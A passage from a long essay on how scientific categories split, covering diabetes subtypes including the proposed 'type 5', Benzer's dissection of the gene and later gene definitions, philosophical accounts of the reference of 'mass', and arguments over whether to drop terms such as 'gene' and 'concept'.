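| Severe autoimmune | antibodies, low insulin secretion | poor control of blood sugar |
| Severe insulin-deficient | no antibodies, low insulin secretion | early need for insulin, more eye disease |
| Severe insulin-resistant | marked insulin resistance | more kidney disease |
| Mild obesity-related | obesity | milder |
| Mild age-related | older at diagnosis | milder |

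Other teams have often found the same groups. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, counted 22 studies that found the four non-autoimmune clusters again and 12 that replicated links to outcomes such as eye disease or death. In *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, researchers reproduced all five clusters among 541 Ghanaians, but 73 per cent fell into the obesity-related cluster, which had no dominant pattern of complications.

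These replications are weaker evidence for separate types than they seem. Researchers using the method, called *k*-means, first choose the number of groups, *k*. The computer places *k* centres among the patients, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients and repeats until nothing changes. This procedure divides any data into groups. If ten people score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, then with *k* set to 2 the method returns a group scoring 1 to 5, with its centre at 3, and a group scoring 6 to 10, with its centre at 8. With *k* set to 5, it can return five pairs. A second sample of people with evenly spread scores would give much the same groups, although neither sample has a gap.

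Critics of the clusters argue that a few continuous measures predict patients' outcomes at least as well as the clusters do. *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* examined this in a nationwide study in 2021. There is reason to expect the critics to be right, because anyone who knows a patient's six measurements can work out the cluster, so the label adds no information and loses some. In the example with ten people, scores of 1 and 5 get the same label, while 5 and 6 get different ones. A cluster could still predict better than a crude model that ignores how the measurements combine, and doctors may find five names easier to use than an equation, but both could be true without there being five diseases.

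The autoimmune cluster is better supported as a distinct disease than the others, because its antibodies point to a known cause. No comparable marker separates the other four clusters.

### Is type 5 a type?

In 1955 the physician Philip Hugh-Jones described young, underweight diabetics in Jamaica who did not fit the familiar types. The World Health Organization listed their condition as malnutrition-related diabetes in 1985 but removed it in 1999, citing insufficient evidence of a link with malnutrition. *Classifying a distinct form of diabetes in lean individuals* (Wadivkar, Jebasingh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the international coding system for diseases has kept a code for it all along, and estimates that 25 million people have it.

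Because his patients seemed to need large doses of insulin, Hugh-Jones believed they were resistant to it. Meredith Hawkins, an endocrinologist in New York, tested this with colleagues in Vellore, India. AJMC's *Type 5 Diabetes* (2026) reports her account. Very high blood sugar distorts any measurement of how well insulin acts, so the team first spent two to three weeks bringing each patient's level down to normal. They then used a refined successor to Himsworth's test, in which researchers infuse insulin at a set rate and measure how much glucose they must add to keep blood sugar steady. The patients responded to insulin about as well as lean people without diabetes, but they secreted too little of it, though more than people with type 1 do.

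In January 2025, 39 researchers met in Vellore and agreed unanimously that this was a distinct form of diabetes. They chose the name "type 5" because other writers had already used types 3 and 4. The International Diabetes Federation (IDF) adopted it that April. *A Distinct New Type of Diabetes Has Officially Been Recognized* (Cassella, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the IDF was urging the WHO to do the same. It quotes some researchers calling the recognition "long overdue" and others calling it "unwarranted".

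There are several good reasons to doubt that type 5 diabetes is a separate disease. Wadivkar and colleagues concede that most undernourished people never develop diabetes, so undernutrition alone can't explain it. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Type 5 diabetes mellitus*, consider it a phenotype for research rather than an established diagnosis, and point out that leanness may be constitutional or may result from uncontrolled diabetes. Leanness isn't rare in type 2 either, since Endotext's *Lean Non-Autoimmune Diabetes in Adults in the Tropics* puts the lean share of type 2 patients at about 5 to 15 per cent even in countries such as Sweden and Britain. Missing antibodies don't rule out type 1, because Nihal Thomas, a leading proponent of type 5, warned in 2026 that the antibodies are much less common than expected among type 1 patients in some populations.

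The boundary is also unsettled. Wadivkar and colleagues list a BMI below 18.5 as a common feature, while Chen and Lu's provisional research criteria allow anything below 23 in Asian populations. An Indian patient who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms has a BMI of about 20.8, which meets Chen and Lu's limit but is above the 18.5 that Wadivkar and colleagues give.

The name "type 5" is also ambiguous. When IDF announced its working group, it equated type 5 with severe insulin-deficient diabetes, the name of one of the Swedish clusters, although few of the Swedes in that cluster can have been chronically undernourished. Another 2026 paper with the same main title as Chen and Lu's, *Type 5 diabetes mellitus*, uses the term for diabetes caused by pancreatic disease. The working group was due to settle the diagnostic criteria and treatment guidelines in 2026, but Yophy (2026), in *Diabète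 de type 5*, reported that both were still in development that October.

### Does the split change the treatment?

The case for recognising type 5 diabetes rests largely on what happens to patients whose doctors mistake it for another type. In 2005, in a Ugandan village clinic, Hawkins met a boy whose doctors had diagnosed type 1 diabetes. They gave him far more insulin than he needed, and he died of low blood sugar. *Type 5 Diabetes Mellitus*, a review of July 2026, warns that standard insulin doses can kill such patients, and that those diagnosed with type 2 often do not respond to tablets. About half of Thomas's patients, however, do respond to tablets, and the other half need insulin. Wadivkar and colleagues acknowledge that no trial has yet tested either treatment in this group. Doctors therefore have good reason not to treat these patients as ordinary type 1 cases, but much less evidence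 about what to do instead.

A sensible test of a split is whether it changes treatment, and some of these splits pass easily. Desmopressin helps people who lack vasopressin but not people who lack insulin, and the reverse is true of insulin. Separating out the single-gene forms also changes treatment. The case for the four non-autoimmune clusters is weaker. Placing a patient in a cluster with a high risk of kidney disease may lead a doctor to check the kidneys more often, but a risk score based on the same measurements would do that too.

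However, a real split can fail the test for a long time. The history of phthisis from Laennec to Koch describes the "therapeutic disappointment" that followed Koch's announcement, and doctors had no drug to cure tuberculosis until the 1940s. In 1882, a patient with tuberculosis and a patient with lung cancer were both likely to die, whatever their doctor called the disease. But doctors could already use the bacillus to predict, for example, which patients could infect their families. When effective drugs arrived, they worked against both consumption and scrofula but not against cancer.

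A difference in treatment doesn't always mean there are two diseases. People who are allergic to penicillin may need a different drug for pneumonia, but nobody concludes that they have a different pneumonia. Different treatments point to different diseases only when the treatments differ because of what is causing the illness.

Type 2 diabetes may have no fixed number of types. If insulin secretion, insulin resistance, weight and age at diagnosis all vary smoothly from patient to patient, then patients really do differ, but doctors choose where to draw the boundaries between types. The same was true of the green stones that grade from jadeite into kosmochlor. A clinic with two drugs might sensibly divide its patients into two groups, and then into three when a third drug arrived, even though it had learned nothing new about them.

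## Does the word "gene" still name one thing?

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, and it later passed from biology into everyday speech, whereas people had used the words "jade", "heat" and "memory" long before scientists took them up. Johannsen wanted his word to commit biologists to as little as possible. *Queer Genes* quotes him calling it "completely free from any hypothesis". He used it to say only that something in eggs, sperm or pollen helps determine what an organism is like.

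The word soon carried much more than that. Robert Meunier (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, traces how geneticists came to expect one unit to do several jobs. By the early 1940s there were five:

1. Parents pass it on. In Gregor Mendel's garden peas, traits such as height did not blend in the offspring, which suggested that parents transmit something in discrete units.
2. It makes a difference to a trait. Early geneticists could detect a gene only when organisms with different versions of it differed visibly.
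3. It recombines. Thomas Hunt Morgan found that fruit flies inherited certain traits together more than half the time, but not always. He concluded that the genes lay in a line on one chromosome, and that matching chromosomes sometimes exchange segments. The farther apart two genes are, the more often an exchange separates them.
4. It mutates, and then copies the change faithfully.
5. It specifies a product. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum used mutant bread moulds to show that a defective gene can block a single chemical step, a finding that became the slogan "one gene, one enzyme".

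Johannsen's definition did not require the same piece of a chromosome to do all of this. Morgan saw genes as like beads on a string, as Gerstein and colleagues (2007) put it in *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* If that were right, each bead would do all the jobs. Chromosomes would exchange segments between beads, a mutation would alter one bead, and each bead would have its own effect.

### Benzer's two tests

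In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had turned to biology, looked inside the gene. This was difficult because two mutations very close together hardly ever recombine, and an ordinary cross would miss the few times they did. *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955), his first report on the work, points out that the experimenter needs a huge number of offspring and a way to find the rare recombinants among them.

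Benzer worked with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Standard T4 multiplies in two strains of the bacterium, B and K, but a group of mutants called rII multiply in B but not in K. *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure* (Benzer, 1959) describes two tests that use this difference.

To test for recombination first, Benzer infected B with two different mutants and let them multiply. He put the offspring on K, where only viruses that had regained the standard form could grow. He compared the two mutants to two damaged tapes of the same piece of music, from which an editor can splice a perfect tape unless the damaged parts overlap. If the gene were an indivisible bead, two mutations in the same gene would always overlap, but many pairs of rII mutants produced standard viruses.

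The results also showed how the inside of the region was laid out. Benzer crossed 19 mutants in all 171 possible pairs and could represent every result as overlaps between segments of a single line. Random results would almost never allow this. There are 2¹⁷¹ ways to answer 171 yes-or-no questions. For any one order of the mutants, 19! of those patterns fit a line, and there are 19! orders to try, so the chance of a fit is at most

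19! × 19! ÷ 2¹⁷¹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁸

Benzer granted that this was stronger evidence against chance than against, say, a branched line. But a simple line was enough to explain the data, as it was for the genes along a chromosome.

His second test was for function. Growth in K might need several steps, and a mutant that failed at any of them would look the same. To separate the steps, Benzer infected K itself with two mutants. The viruses would multiply if the mutants were defective in different functions, because each could supply what the other lacked, but not if both were defective in the same function. This arrangement, with one mutation on each virus, is called *trans*. For comparison, he also tested the *cis* arrangement, with both mutations on one virus and a standard virus added. The *cis* infections always succeeded, so a *trans* infection could fail only because of how the mutations were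 distributed between the two viruses. According to Harvard University's account, the fly geneticist Edward Lewis had developed this cis-trans test.

The mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any A mutant and any B mutant could make up for each other's defects, but two mutants from the same group could not. Benzer compared these groups with his map and found that all the A mutations lay to the left of a certain point and all the B mutations to the right. A few mutants were defective in both functions, and their mutations extended across the boundary.

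Benzer's results show that the two tests measured different things, much as the cases of H.M. and K.F. showed that memory is not a single capacity. Whether two mutations belonged to the same functional unit did not simply depend on how close together they lay. Mutants 164 and 638 lay very close together and rarely recombined, yet they made up for each other in K. Mutants 164 and 168 recombined readily in B but could not make up for each other in K.

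### Cistron, recon and muton

Benzer defined a separate unit for each of the gene's three roles. He named the unit of function the cistron, after the cis-trans test. *The Substructure of Genes*, a chapter of *The Molecular Basis of Evolution*, gives his definitions of the other two units.

| Unit | Definition | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Cistron | a segment within which mutants cannot make up for one another in the cis-trans test | hundreds of nucleotides or more |
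| Recon | the smallest element that recombination can exchange but not divide | two nucleotide pairs or fewer |
| Muton | the smallest element that produces a mutant when altered | possibly one nucleotide pair |

Nucleotides are the chemical links in each strand of DNA, and they pair up across the two strands. Benzer estimated that the rII region, with its two cistrons, was about a thousand nucleotides long. To estimate the size of the recon, he assumed that T4's DNA had about 80,000 nucleotide pairs and that its genetic map was about 800 units long, so each pair took up 0.01 units. Some of the closest mutations he could separate were about 0.02 units apart, or two pairs. Later work lengthened the map to 1,500 units, and according to Harvard University's account, his smallest unit of recombination was less than two nucleotides.

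The muton needed a different measurement. Suppose that three mutations lie in a row, with 0.10 units between the outer two and 0.04 units between each of them and the middle one. The two short distances add up to only 0.08, so the middle mutation itself must take up the missing 0.02 units, again about two pairs. (These distances are invented, but the method is Benzer's.)

The biologist Sydney Brenner said in an interview for Web of Stories that Benzer had "reduced the classical gene to an absurdity". Benzer had split the gene into three units, but Meunier notes that only one of their names, "cistron", came into some use. The other two, "recon" and "muton", probably didn't catch on because both units turned out to be about a single nucleotide pair, which already had a name.

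### What broke the match between gene and product

The cistron was now the obvious successor to "gene". Biologists took it to be the stretch of DNA that specifies one protein chain. To make a protein, a cell copies the DNA into RNA and reads the RNA three letters at a time, with each triplet standing for one amino acid. Some RNA never becomes protein and instead does a job in the cell itself. Biologists knew of such cases early on, including the RNA that helps to assemble proteins, and could fit them into the definition by counting a useful RNA as a product too.

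A harder case emerged in 1977, when researchers discovered that a gene's coding sequence can lie in separate pieces. The cell copies the whole stretch, cuts out the parts in between, called introns, and joins the remaining parts, called exons. It can also join the exons in different combinations to make several proteins from one gene. By 2007, a carefully checked catalogue of human genes listed an average of 5.4 RNA transcripts for each location.

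Biologists then had to decide which transcripts belonged to the same gene. The question became practical when geneticists bet on the number of human genes in a contest called Gene Sweepstake. According to Gerstein and colleagues, the contest's web page originally defined a gene as a set of transcripts connected by shared exons. Suppose one transcript contains exons 1 and 2, another contains 2 and 3, and a third contains 3 and 4. The first and third share no exons, but the rule puts them in the same gene because each shares an exon with the second.

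Genes can also overlap. One can lie inside an intron of another, or two can use the same DNA on opposite strands. Cells can also read the same letters in different triplets. The sequence ATGGCATCA gives ATG, GCA and TCA if reading starts at the first letter, but TGG and CAT if it starts at the second. The human gene CDKN2A, which helps to suppress tumours, yields two completely different proteins in this way. In trans-splicing, by contrast, the cell joins RNA copied from separate places, sometimes from different chromosomes, into one transcript.

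### The definition after ENCODE

Many biologists treated these cases as complications and kept the basic idea of a gene. That became harder after the pilot phase of ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. The pilot covered 1 per cent of the genome, and researchers examined 399 well-studied protein-coding locations in 12 tissues. At more than half of them, transcription sometimes began upstream of the known starting point, and some transcripts ran through two or three neighbouring genes. If biologists had defined a gene as a cluster of overlapping transcripts, large parts of chromosomes would each have counted as a single gene.

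Gerstein and colleagues considered declaring the concept dead and decided to patch it. They proposed to define a gene as a "union of genomic sequences" that together encode a coherent set of functional products, which may overlap. To apply this, a biologist starts from the finished products and works backwards:

1. List the functional proteins and functional RNAs that a region produces.
2. Trace each one back to the exact DNA (or, in some viruses, RNA) that encodes it.
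3. If two proteins use overlapping sequences, put all of their coding sequences into one gene. Do the same for RNAs, but keep proteins and RNAs apart.

In the worked example, one region yields five proteins and one functional RNA, which count as four genes under the rule. Three of the proteins have overlapping sequences, so they share one gene. The other two proteins each have their own gene, and so does the RNA, although its DNA overlaps with that of two of the protein genes. CDKN2A encodes two unrelated proteins but counts as one gene, because a mutation in the DNA they share could affect both.

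The definition makes genes countable, which was one of its aims, but it no longer treats a gene as one place on a chromosome, since the pieces of a gene may lie on different chromosomes. It also leaves out the DNA that controls when and where a gene is active. Gerstein and colleagues call such regions "gene-associated" and point out that a region may control several genes and that a gene may have many control regions, some of them far away.

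Gerstein and colleagues' definition also depends on what counts as "functional". Some transcripts may be noise, and the amount of transcription an experiment detects depends heavily on the thresholds researchers choose. Gerstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have moved the difficulty from "what is a gene?" to "what is a function?". Sandwalk's *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (2007), a blog post about their proposal, instead defines a gene more simply as a DNA sequence that is transcribed to produce a functional product, but this definition has the same problem. It includes introns, which the cell transcribes and then discards, whereas Gerstein and colleagues exclude them.

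### Predicting a trait and building a body

Both definitions describe the gene as the source of a product. But a change in a control region can alter a trait without altering any product's sequence, and a breeder or doctor would still want to call the altered trait genetic. The philosopher Lenny Moss, as summarised by Meunier, separates these two uses of the word. A gene-P predicts a trait, or phenotype. A gene-D is a resource for development, typically a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes particular molecules.

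A gene-P has to specify very little about the DNA. Benzer could predict that a virus with a mutation anywhere in the rII region would fail in K, without knowing what the standard virus made from that region. A gene-P can even be a missing piece of chromosome, or a change in DNA that only separates other working parts. A gene-D has a definite sequence but isn't tied to a particular trait. The body may use its products in many tissues and at different ages, and each trait they affect also depends on many other genes.

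Sometimes the same DNA is both a gene-P and a gene-D. An altered glucokinase gene predicts slightly raised blood sugar, and cells use the gene to make an enzyme. But a control region can be a gene-P without encoding any product. Conversely, when researchers delete a gene-D, development often does not change as they expected, because other molecules compensate.

According to Moss, people go wrong when they combine the two and suppose that a gene for blue eyes contains instructions for making blue eyes. They take the prediction from the gene-P and the idea of instructions from the gene-D, but a gene-D's instructions are for making a molecule. As with other undifferentiated concepts, people carry conclusions from one use over to the other. Talk of a "gay gene" invites the same mistake. *Queer Genes* criticises researchers for assuming that such a gene is a molecule that somehow determines behaviour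 or identity. A statistical link between a stretch of DNA and a trait would be evidence for a gene-P at most.

Biologists in different fields use the word "gene" differently. Meunier reports that a 2004 study by Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and colleagues found that biologists who identified with different subfields preferred different concepts of the gene. This alone would not show that the category has split, since people who share a concept can still disagree about its definition. But the preferences also match what biologists need for their work. Plant breeders and many medical researchers need a predictor, while people who label genome databases need a sequence they can recognise. *Models of the Gene Must Inform Data-Mining Strategies in Genomics* (2020) points out that anyone who designs such a database must decide whether to build it around exons, transcripts or larger groupings such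 as gene families.

### Why genes do not sort like jade

The category of jade split because its samples were of two kinds, and a dealer can sort most pieces into nephrite and jadeite by weighing and measuring them. Genes can't be sorted this way. Each cistron contains hundreds of recons, so a pile of cistrons would already include most of the recons. The glucokinase gene belongs in both of Moss's categories, and part of CDKN2A encodes two proteins at once. The category of gene split because biologists had given one unit several jobs, and the parts of the genome that do those jobs overlap, nest inside one another or lie far apart.

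Heat is a closer comparison, since its instances did not divide into separate groups either. But Black could use heat capacities to convert an amount of heat into degrees, except during melting and boiling. No such rule connects the older and newer vocabularies of genetics. In the 1970s the philosopher David Hull argued that their terms match many to many. A version of a gene is dominant, for example, if one copy is enough to produce its effect. Many different molecular arrangements can make a version dominant, and a single molecular mechanism can play a part in several patterns of inheritance. A biologist can therefore infer fairly little about the DNA behind a trait from knowing that it is dominant.

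### Does the loose word help research?

Some critics think biologists should stop organising their work around genes. *Beyond the Gene* (2007) proposes replacing the gene concept with a framework that starts from DNA itself. Others object that talking about genes overstates their role in development relative to everything else in the cell.

Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, set out two replies. Kenneth Waters argues that genes get so much attention because they are useful for investigation. On his account, classical geneticists knew that genes were involved in a great many processes, and they used mutations to interfere with a process and see what happened. They did this without a general theory that put genes in charge of development. Fiona Cowie goes further and suggests that the confusion itself was productive. She thinks many discoveries and better concepts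 came from the "jostling" between apparently incompatible ideas of the gene, such as a thing that copies itself, a site of mutation and a source of proteins. If biologists had dropped one of these ideas too early, they might never have worked out how it was related to the others.

The evidence for Waters's claim is good. Geneticists studying how a fly embryo is organised first found the relevant genes through mutants and crosses, then used those results to locate and copy the DNA. They began with a gene-P and ended with a gene-D, and having one word for both did not stop them. Cowie's claim is harder to test because it concerns what would have happened if biologists had dropped one of these ideas, and she admits this is speculative. Benzer's work supports her only in part. He started from the loose classical gene, but he made progress by giving each of its roles its own test and name.

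## What did the old word refer to, and should it be kept?

Morgan wrote about genes for decades before Benzer showed that the unit of function is hundreds of times longer than the unit of recombination. Did Morgan's word "gene" refer to one of these units, both, or neither? Philosophers have often discussed this kind of question with the example of "mass" as Newton's followers used the word, because exact formulas relate the two quantities that could now be called mass.

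In Einstein's theory of relativity, a body's rest mass is the same at every speed, while its relativistic mass grows as it speeds up:

relativistic mass = rest mass ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth circles the Sun, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, too little for Newton's followers to notice. Yet their sentence "momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass, which leaves open whether it was true when they wrote it.

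### Partial reference

Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that nothing settled which quantity the Newtonian word "mass" stood for, and that it partially referred to each. Under his rule, a sentence is true if it holds on every reading of the word, false if it fails on every reading, and neither if it holds on one reading and fails on another.

| Newtonian sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
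|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum. | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed. | false | false | false |

The sentence in the last row is false, although it combines two sentences that are not false. By Field's rule, the Newtonians were neither right nor wrong to say that momentum is mass times velocity. Their mistake was to assume that a single quantity had both properties.

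Field denies that there is a hidden fact about which of the two quantities the Newtonians meant. His later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* illustrates why with the two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. If a foreign community had a word for one of them, nothing in its mathematics could favour translating the word as *i* rather than −*i*, because the two roots are mathematically so alike. Field concludes that neither translation is the correct one. "Mass" is a less tidy case, because rest mass and relativistic mass are not alike in this way. Newton introduced mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which sounds more like rest mass, so someone could argue that the word was closer in meaning to rest mass from the start.

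Thomas Kuhn disagreed. In a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, he pointed out that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy, and concluded that the two words refer to different things. But if the old word referred to neither modern quantity, it is hard to see what it did refer to. Then even the first sentence in the table would not be true, although engineers and astronomers relied on sentences like it for two centuries.

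Field's account also works for "heat" as the Florentine Experimenters used it. "A cooling poker loses heat" is true of both temperature and amount of heat, but "melting ice takes in heat" is true only of amount of heat. "Jade" doesn't need Field's account, because one word can cover two minerals, as "parent" covers mothers and fathers, so a sentence about all jade is false if it fails for either mineral. No broader quantity covers both rest mass and relativistic mass in this way.

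### Reference that varies with the occasion

In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) asks what a word refers to each time someone uses it. He traces each use to an initiating event, in which someone either was in contact with a thing or set out to refer to whatever fits a description. A word's reference potential is the set of events that speakers would accept as its starting points. For example, chemists in two laboratories may use the same name for a substance but identify it by different procedures for producing it. In sharing the name, they presuppose that both procedures yield the same substance. If that turns out to be false, the category splits.

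Kitcher decides which event lies behind a particular use of a word by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they did. Scientists generally want to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a physicist defines mass as momentum divided by velocity and means to stick to that definition. The word then refers to relativistic mass, and "momentum is mass times velocity" is true. If another physicist defines mass as whatever stays the same when a body speeds up, the word refers to rest mass and the same sentence is false. On this account, some Newtonians who wrote that sentence were right and others were wrong.

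This account works well for the early geneticists who doubted or denied that genes were parts of chromosomes. Kitcher argues that they were still referring to segments of chromosomes, because those segments caused the effects they followed in breeding experiments. So they were talking about genes but had a false belief about them. But they did not always refer to the same segments, since different uses of "gene" divided the chromosome differently.

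Kitcher's account is less helpful with a law stated in a textbook. The textbook's author probably wanted to agree with colleagues, to name a natural kind and to satisfy every accepted definition of mass, and no fact about the author favours one quantity over the other. A historian who chooses one anyway may be using hindsight to pick whichever reading makes the old sentence true. For sentences like these, Kitcher's account seems to need something like Field's.

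### Vagueness settled by decision

LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, extends his explanation of jade to scientific language in general. In LaPorte's view, the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and scientists made it true by refining the meanings of its words rather than discovering that it was true. Kripke would say instead that people corrected a mistake about whales. Physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, so "momentum is mass times velocity" is false in their language. It would be true if they had reserved the word for relativistic mass. Neither choice would show that the Newtonians had said something false, because their word had not yet acquired either meaning.

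The names of gemstones support LaPorte's claim that hidden structure does not dictate how people extend a word. According to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, people first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with the same basic make-up. Sapphire has the same basic make-up as ruby, but nobody calls a sapphire a blue ruby. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, biologists who want each group to include all the descendants of a common ancestor can either count birds as dinosaurs or stop treating dinosaurs as a proper group.

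There can still be good reasons for a decision about a word. The physicist Strassler points out that relativistic mass preserves Newton's formula for momentum, but that force then equals mass times acceleration only for some directions of the force. Someone who redefines "mass" to keep Newton's formulas therefore can't keep them both, which is a reason to prefer rest mass.

Scientists can often put off such decisions for a long time. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that it is usually unclear which parts of a theory define its terms, and that this is usually harmless. He suggests that chemists might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, which differ from element to element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. One chemist may treat the ratios as part of the definition and another as a discovery about atoms, but both are talking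 about the same things. When different versions of a definition refer to different things, Papineau recommends tightening the definition, which is close to what LaPorte thinks scientists do.

The three accounts disagree about how to assess the Newtonians' sentences, but they agree on what the Newtonians got wrong about the world. The Newtonians' two beliefs about mass imply that doubling a body's speed doubles its momentum. In fact, going from three tenths to six tenths of the speed of light multiplies the momentum by about 2.4. The prediction does not contain the word "mass", so it is false whatever the word referred to. The choice between accounts matters more when someone has to act on an old sentence, such as a law or a promise, whose key word has since split.

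### What became of the words

People still have to decide whether to keep using a word, whatever it used to refer to. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, describe four options for a term that has turned out to have several useful meanings. Pluralists keep the term, and either use it as before or avoid relying on it in theoretical work. Eliminativists either replace it with modified versions, such as "biospecies" and "ecospecies" for "species", or drop it altogether.

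| Category | What broke it | What became of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | chemical analysis of white and green stones | kept as a cover term for nephrite and jadeite |
| Heat | mixtures of mercury and water; melting ice | narrowed in physics to energy passing from hotter to colder bodies; kept in several senses elsewhere |
| Memory | patients who lost one ability and kept another | kept as a cover term |
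| Consumption | autopsies, then the discovery of the bacillus | replaced by "tuberculosis" and the names of other diseases |
| Diabetes | sweet and tasteless urine | narrowed in ordinary use to diabetes mellitus; specialists are replacing "diabetes insipidus" |
| Diabetes mellitus | tests of the response to insulin; antibodies; genes | kept as a cover term for several types |
| Gene | Benzer's tests; genes that lie in pieces or overlap | kept in several senses |

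The evidence that split a category does not seem to determine what happened to its word. A broad word may last because people still find the broad grouping useful, as carvers do with jade and psychology textbook writers do with memory. Once doctors could test for the tuberculosis bacillus, they had much less reason to group patients by their wasting. Habit can also preserve a word, as it did with "diabetes insipidus".

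### When to drop a term

Taylor and Vickers offer two rules for deciding when to eliminate a term, other things being equal:

1. The more theoretical roles a term has, the stronger the case for dropping it, because it probably means something slightly different in each.
2. The more an argument hinges on a term, the stronger the case for dropping it from that argument.

Taylor and Vickers apply the rules to one discussion at a time. Materials scientists use "hard" for resistance to scratching, denting or breaking, and for other properties too. In 1942 one of them, S. R. Williams, concluded that they should keep the word. Taylor and Vickers agree that it is fine in conversation, but see no point in using it where the differences between those properties matter.

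Taylor and Vickers think that keeping the old word and defining it carefully often fails. Their example is a dispute about whether classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and electromagnetic fields, is inconsistent. Mathias Frisch said it was, and Gordon Belot and others disagreed. Both sides had nearly the same theory in mind, but small differences in what they included made Frisch's version inconsistent and his critics' version consistent. Frisch had explained how he was using the word "theory", but his critics still thought he was mistaken. The hospital errors with diabetes insipidus are better evidence for the same point, since specialists had clear definitions of both diseases.

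Taylor and Vickers also claim that elimination is foolproof, since nobody can misunderstand a word that nobody uses, and that dropping a term unnecessarily does little harm. But elimination only prevents misunderstanding of the old word. The words that replace it can split in turn, as "jadeite" did, and Taylor and Vickers accept that no definition will capture the narrower concepts exactly.

Defenders of loose terms deny that dropping them does little harm. Ingo Brigandt argued that biologists should keep the general notion of a species, and Conix and Chi borrow his idea that a concept can be "investigative", meaning that it gives researchers a way into a subject they do not yet understand. Biologists have divided "species" into more than thirty narrower concepts, but the general word still marks out what those concepts are about. Cowie defends "innate" on similar grounds. People cannot investigate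 something without some way of thinking about it, and she thinks this word lets them think about features of development they do not yet fully understand.

Conix and Chi's main example is the term "natural kind". Hacking wanted philosophers to give it up, because the standard examples of natural kinds include things as different as tigers, gold, heat and multiple sclerosis. He predicted that any helpful discussion of science would improve if someone deleted every mention of natural kinds. Conix and Chi grant that no single theory covers all these examples, but reply that scientists treat some classifications as reflections of the world and others as mere tools. Chemists, for example, regard the periodic table as reflecting the world in a way that the classification of enzymes does not. "Natural kind" gives philosophers a name for this difference while they try to explain it. Conix and Chi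 add that patterns in the published literature show that the term holds a research community together. This is weaker support for keeping the term, because researchers can cite one another for decades without learning much.

This reply is a stronger objection to the first of Taylor and Vickers's rules than to the second. The first rule counts a term's many roles against it, whereas Cowie thinks the many roles of "gene" helped biologists. The second rule, about arguments that depend on a term, avoids this objection. A geneticist can use "gene" to say what a project is about and still replace it with "cistron" or "exon" in the step where a conclusion depends on the difference.

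### The dispute over "concept"

Psychologists have argued for decades about what concepts are, and the philosopher Edouard Machery thinks the word "concept" contributes to the dispute. Löhr (2023) reconstructs his argument in *Are concepts a natural kind?* According to Machery, when psychologists talk about someone's concept of dogs, they mean the knowledge about dogs that comes to mind by default, in any context, when that person makes judgments about them. He argues that there are three kinds of such knowledge. A prototype stores typical features, such as barking. An exemplar stores what someone knows about a particular dog, such as Fido. A theory stores causal or general knowledge, such as the fact that dogs give birth to dogs.

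Each kind of concept explains a different experimental result. Prototypes explain well why people recognise typical birds as birds faster than unusual ones. People also sometimes classify a thing by its resemblance to a remembered individual, and sometimes by hidden properties, such as gold's atomic number.

Machery also thinks that the mind compares things with prototypes and exemplars in different ways. In a made-up example, one animal's similarity to three known dogs is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, while another's is 0.5 to each. If we add the scores, both animals total 1.5. Exemplar models usually give close matches extra weight. If we square the scores before adding them, the first animal gets 0.99 and the second 0.75, so the first is more likely to be classified as a dog. Machery concludes that prototypes, exemplars and theories are three natural kinds, that psychologists have been arguing pointlessly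 about which of them concepts really are, and that they should drop the word "concept".

Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, criticised this argument but thought that concepts might split for other reasons. The mind may need separately processed representations for different abilities, or for different kinds of category. They left both possibilities to future research. In his reply, *How to Split Concepts* (2006), Machery rejected their main objection and found neither of their own arguments for a split promising.

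Löhr thinks that "concept" may name a single natural kind after all. He sees no reason to restrict concepts to knowledge that comes to mind in every context, and many psychologists now think that what comes to mind changes with the situation. He attributes the experimental results to how memory organises information so that the relevant parts become available, rather than to the type of content. Knowing that dogs bark, for example, would not help someone recognise a dog if they couldn't bring it to mind at the right moment. Löhr thinks that prototypes, exemplars and theories may all be organised in the same way. People may call tomatoes vegetables in one setting and fruit in another, but on reflection they notice the conflict and revise one of the beliefs, which suggests that the beliefs belong to one connected body of information.

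Löhr's argument is stronger against Machery's claim about content than against his claim about how the mind makes comparisons. Even if all the information about the three known dogs were equally available, the result would still depend on whether the similarities add up or close matches count extra. A shared way of organising memory is also a fairly weak basis for a natural kind unless psychologists can use it to predict something about exemplars from what they have learned about prototypes.

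Yet Löhr agrees with Machery that it is pointless to ask whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories. Taylor and Vickers's second rule implies the same practical advice, since an argument about what concepts are depends entirely on the word "concept". They use the word freely in their own paper because nothing in it depends on exactly what concepts are.

### What else a term can do

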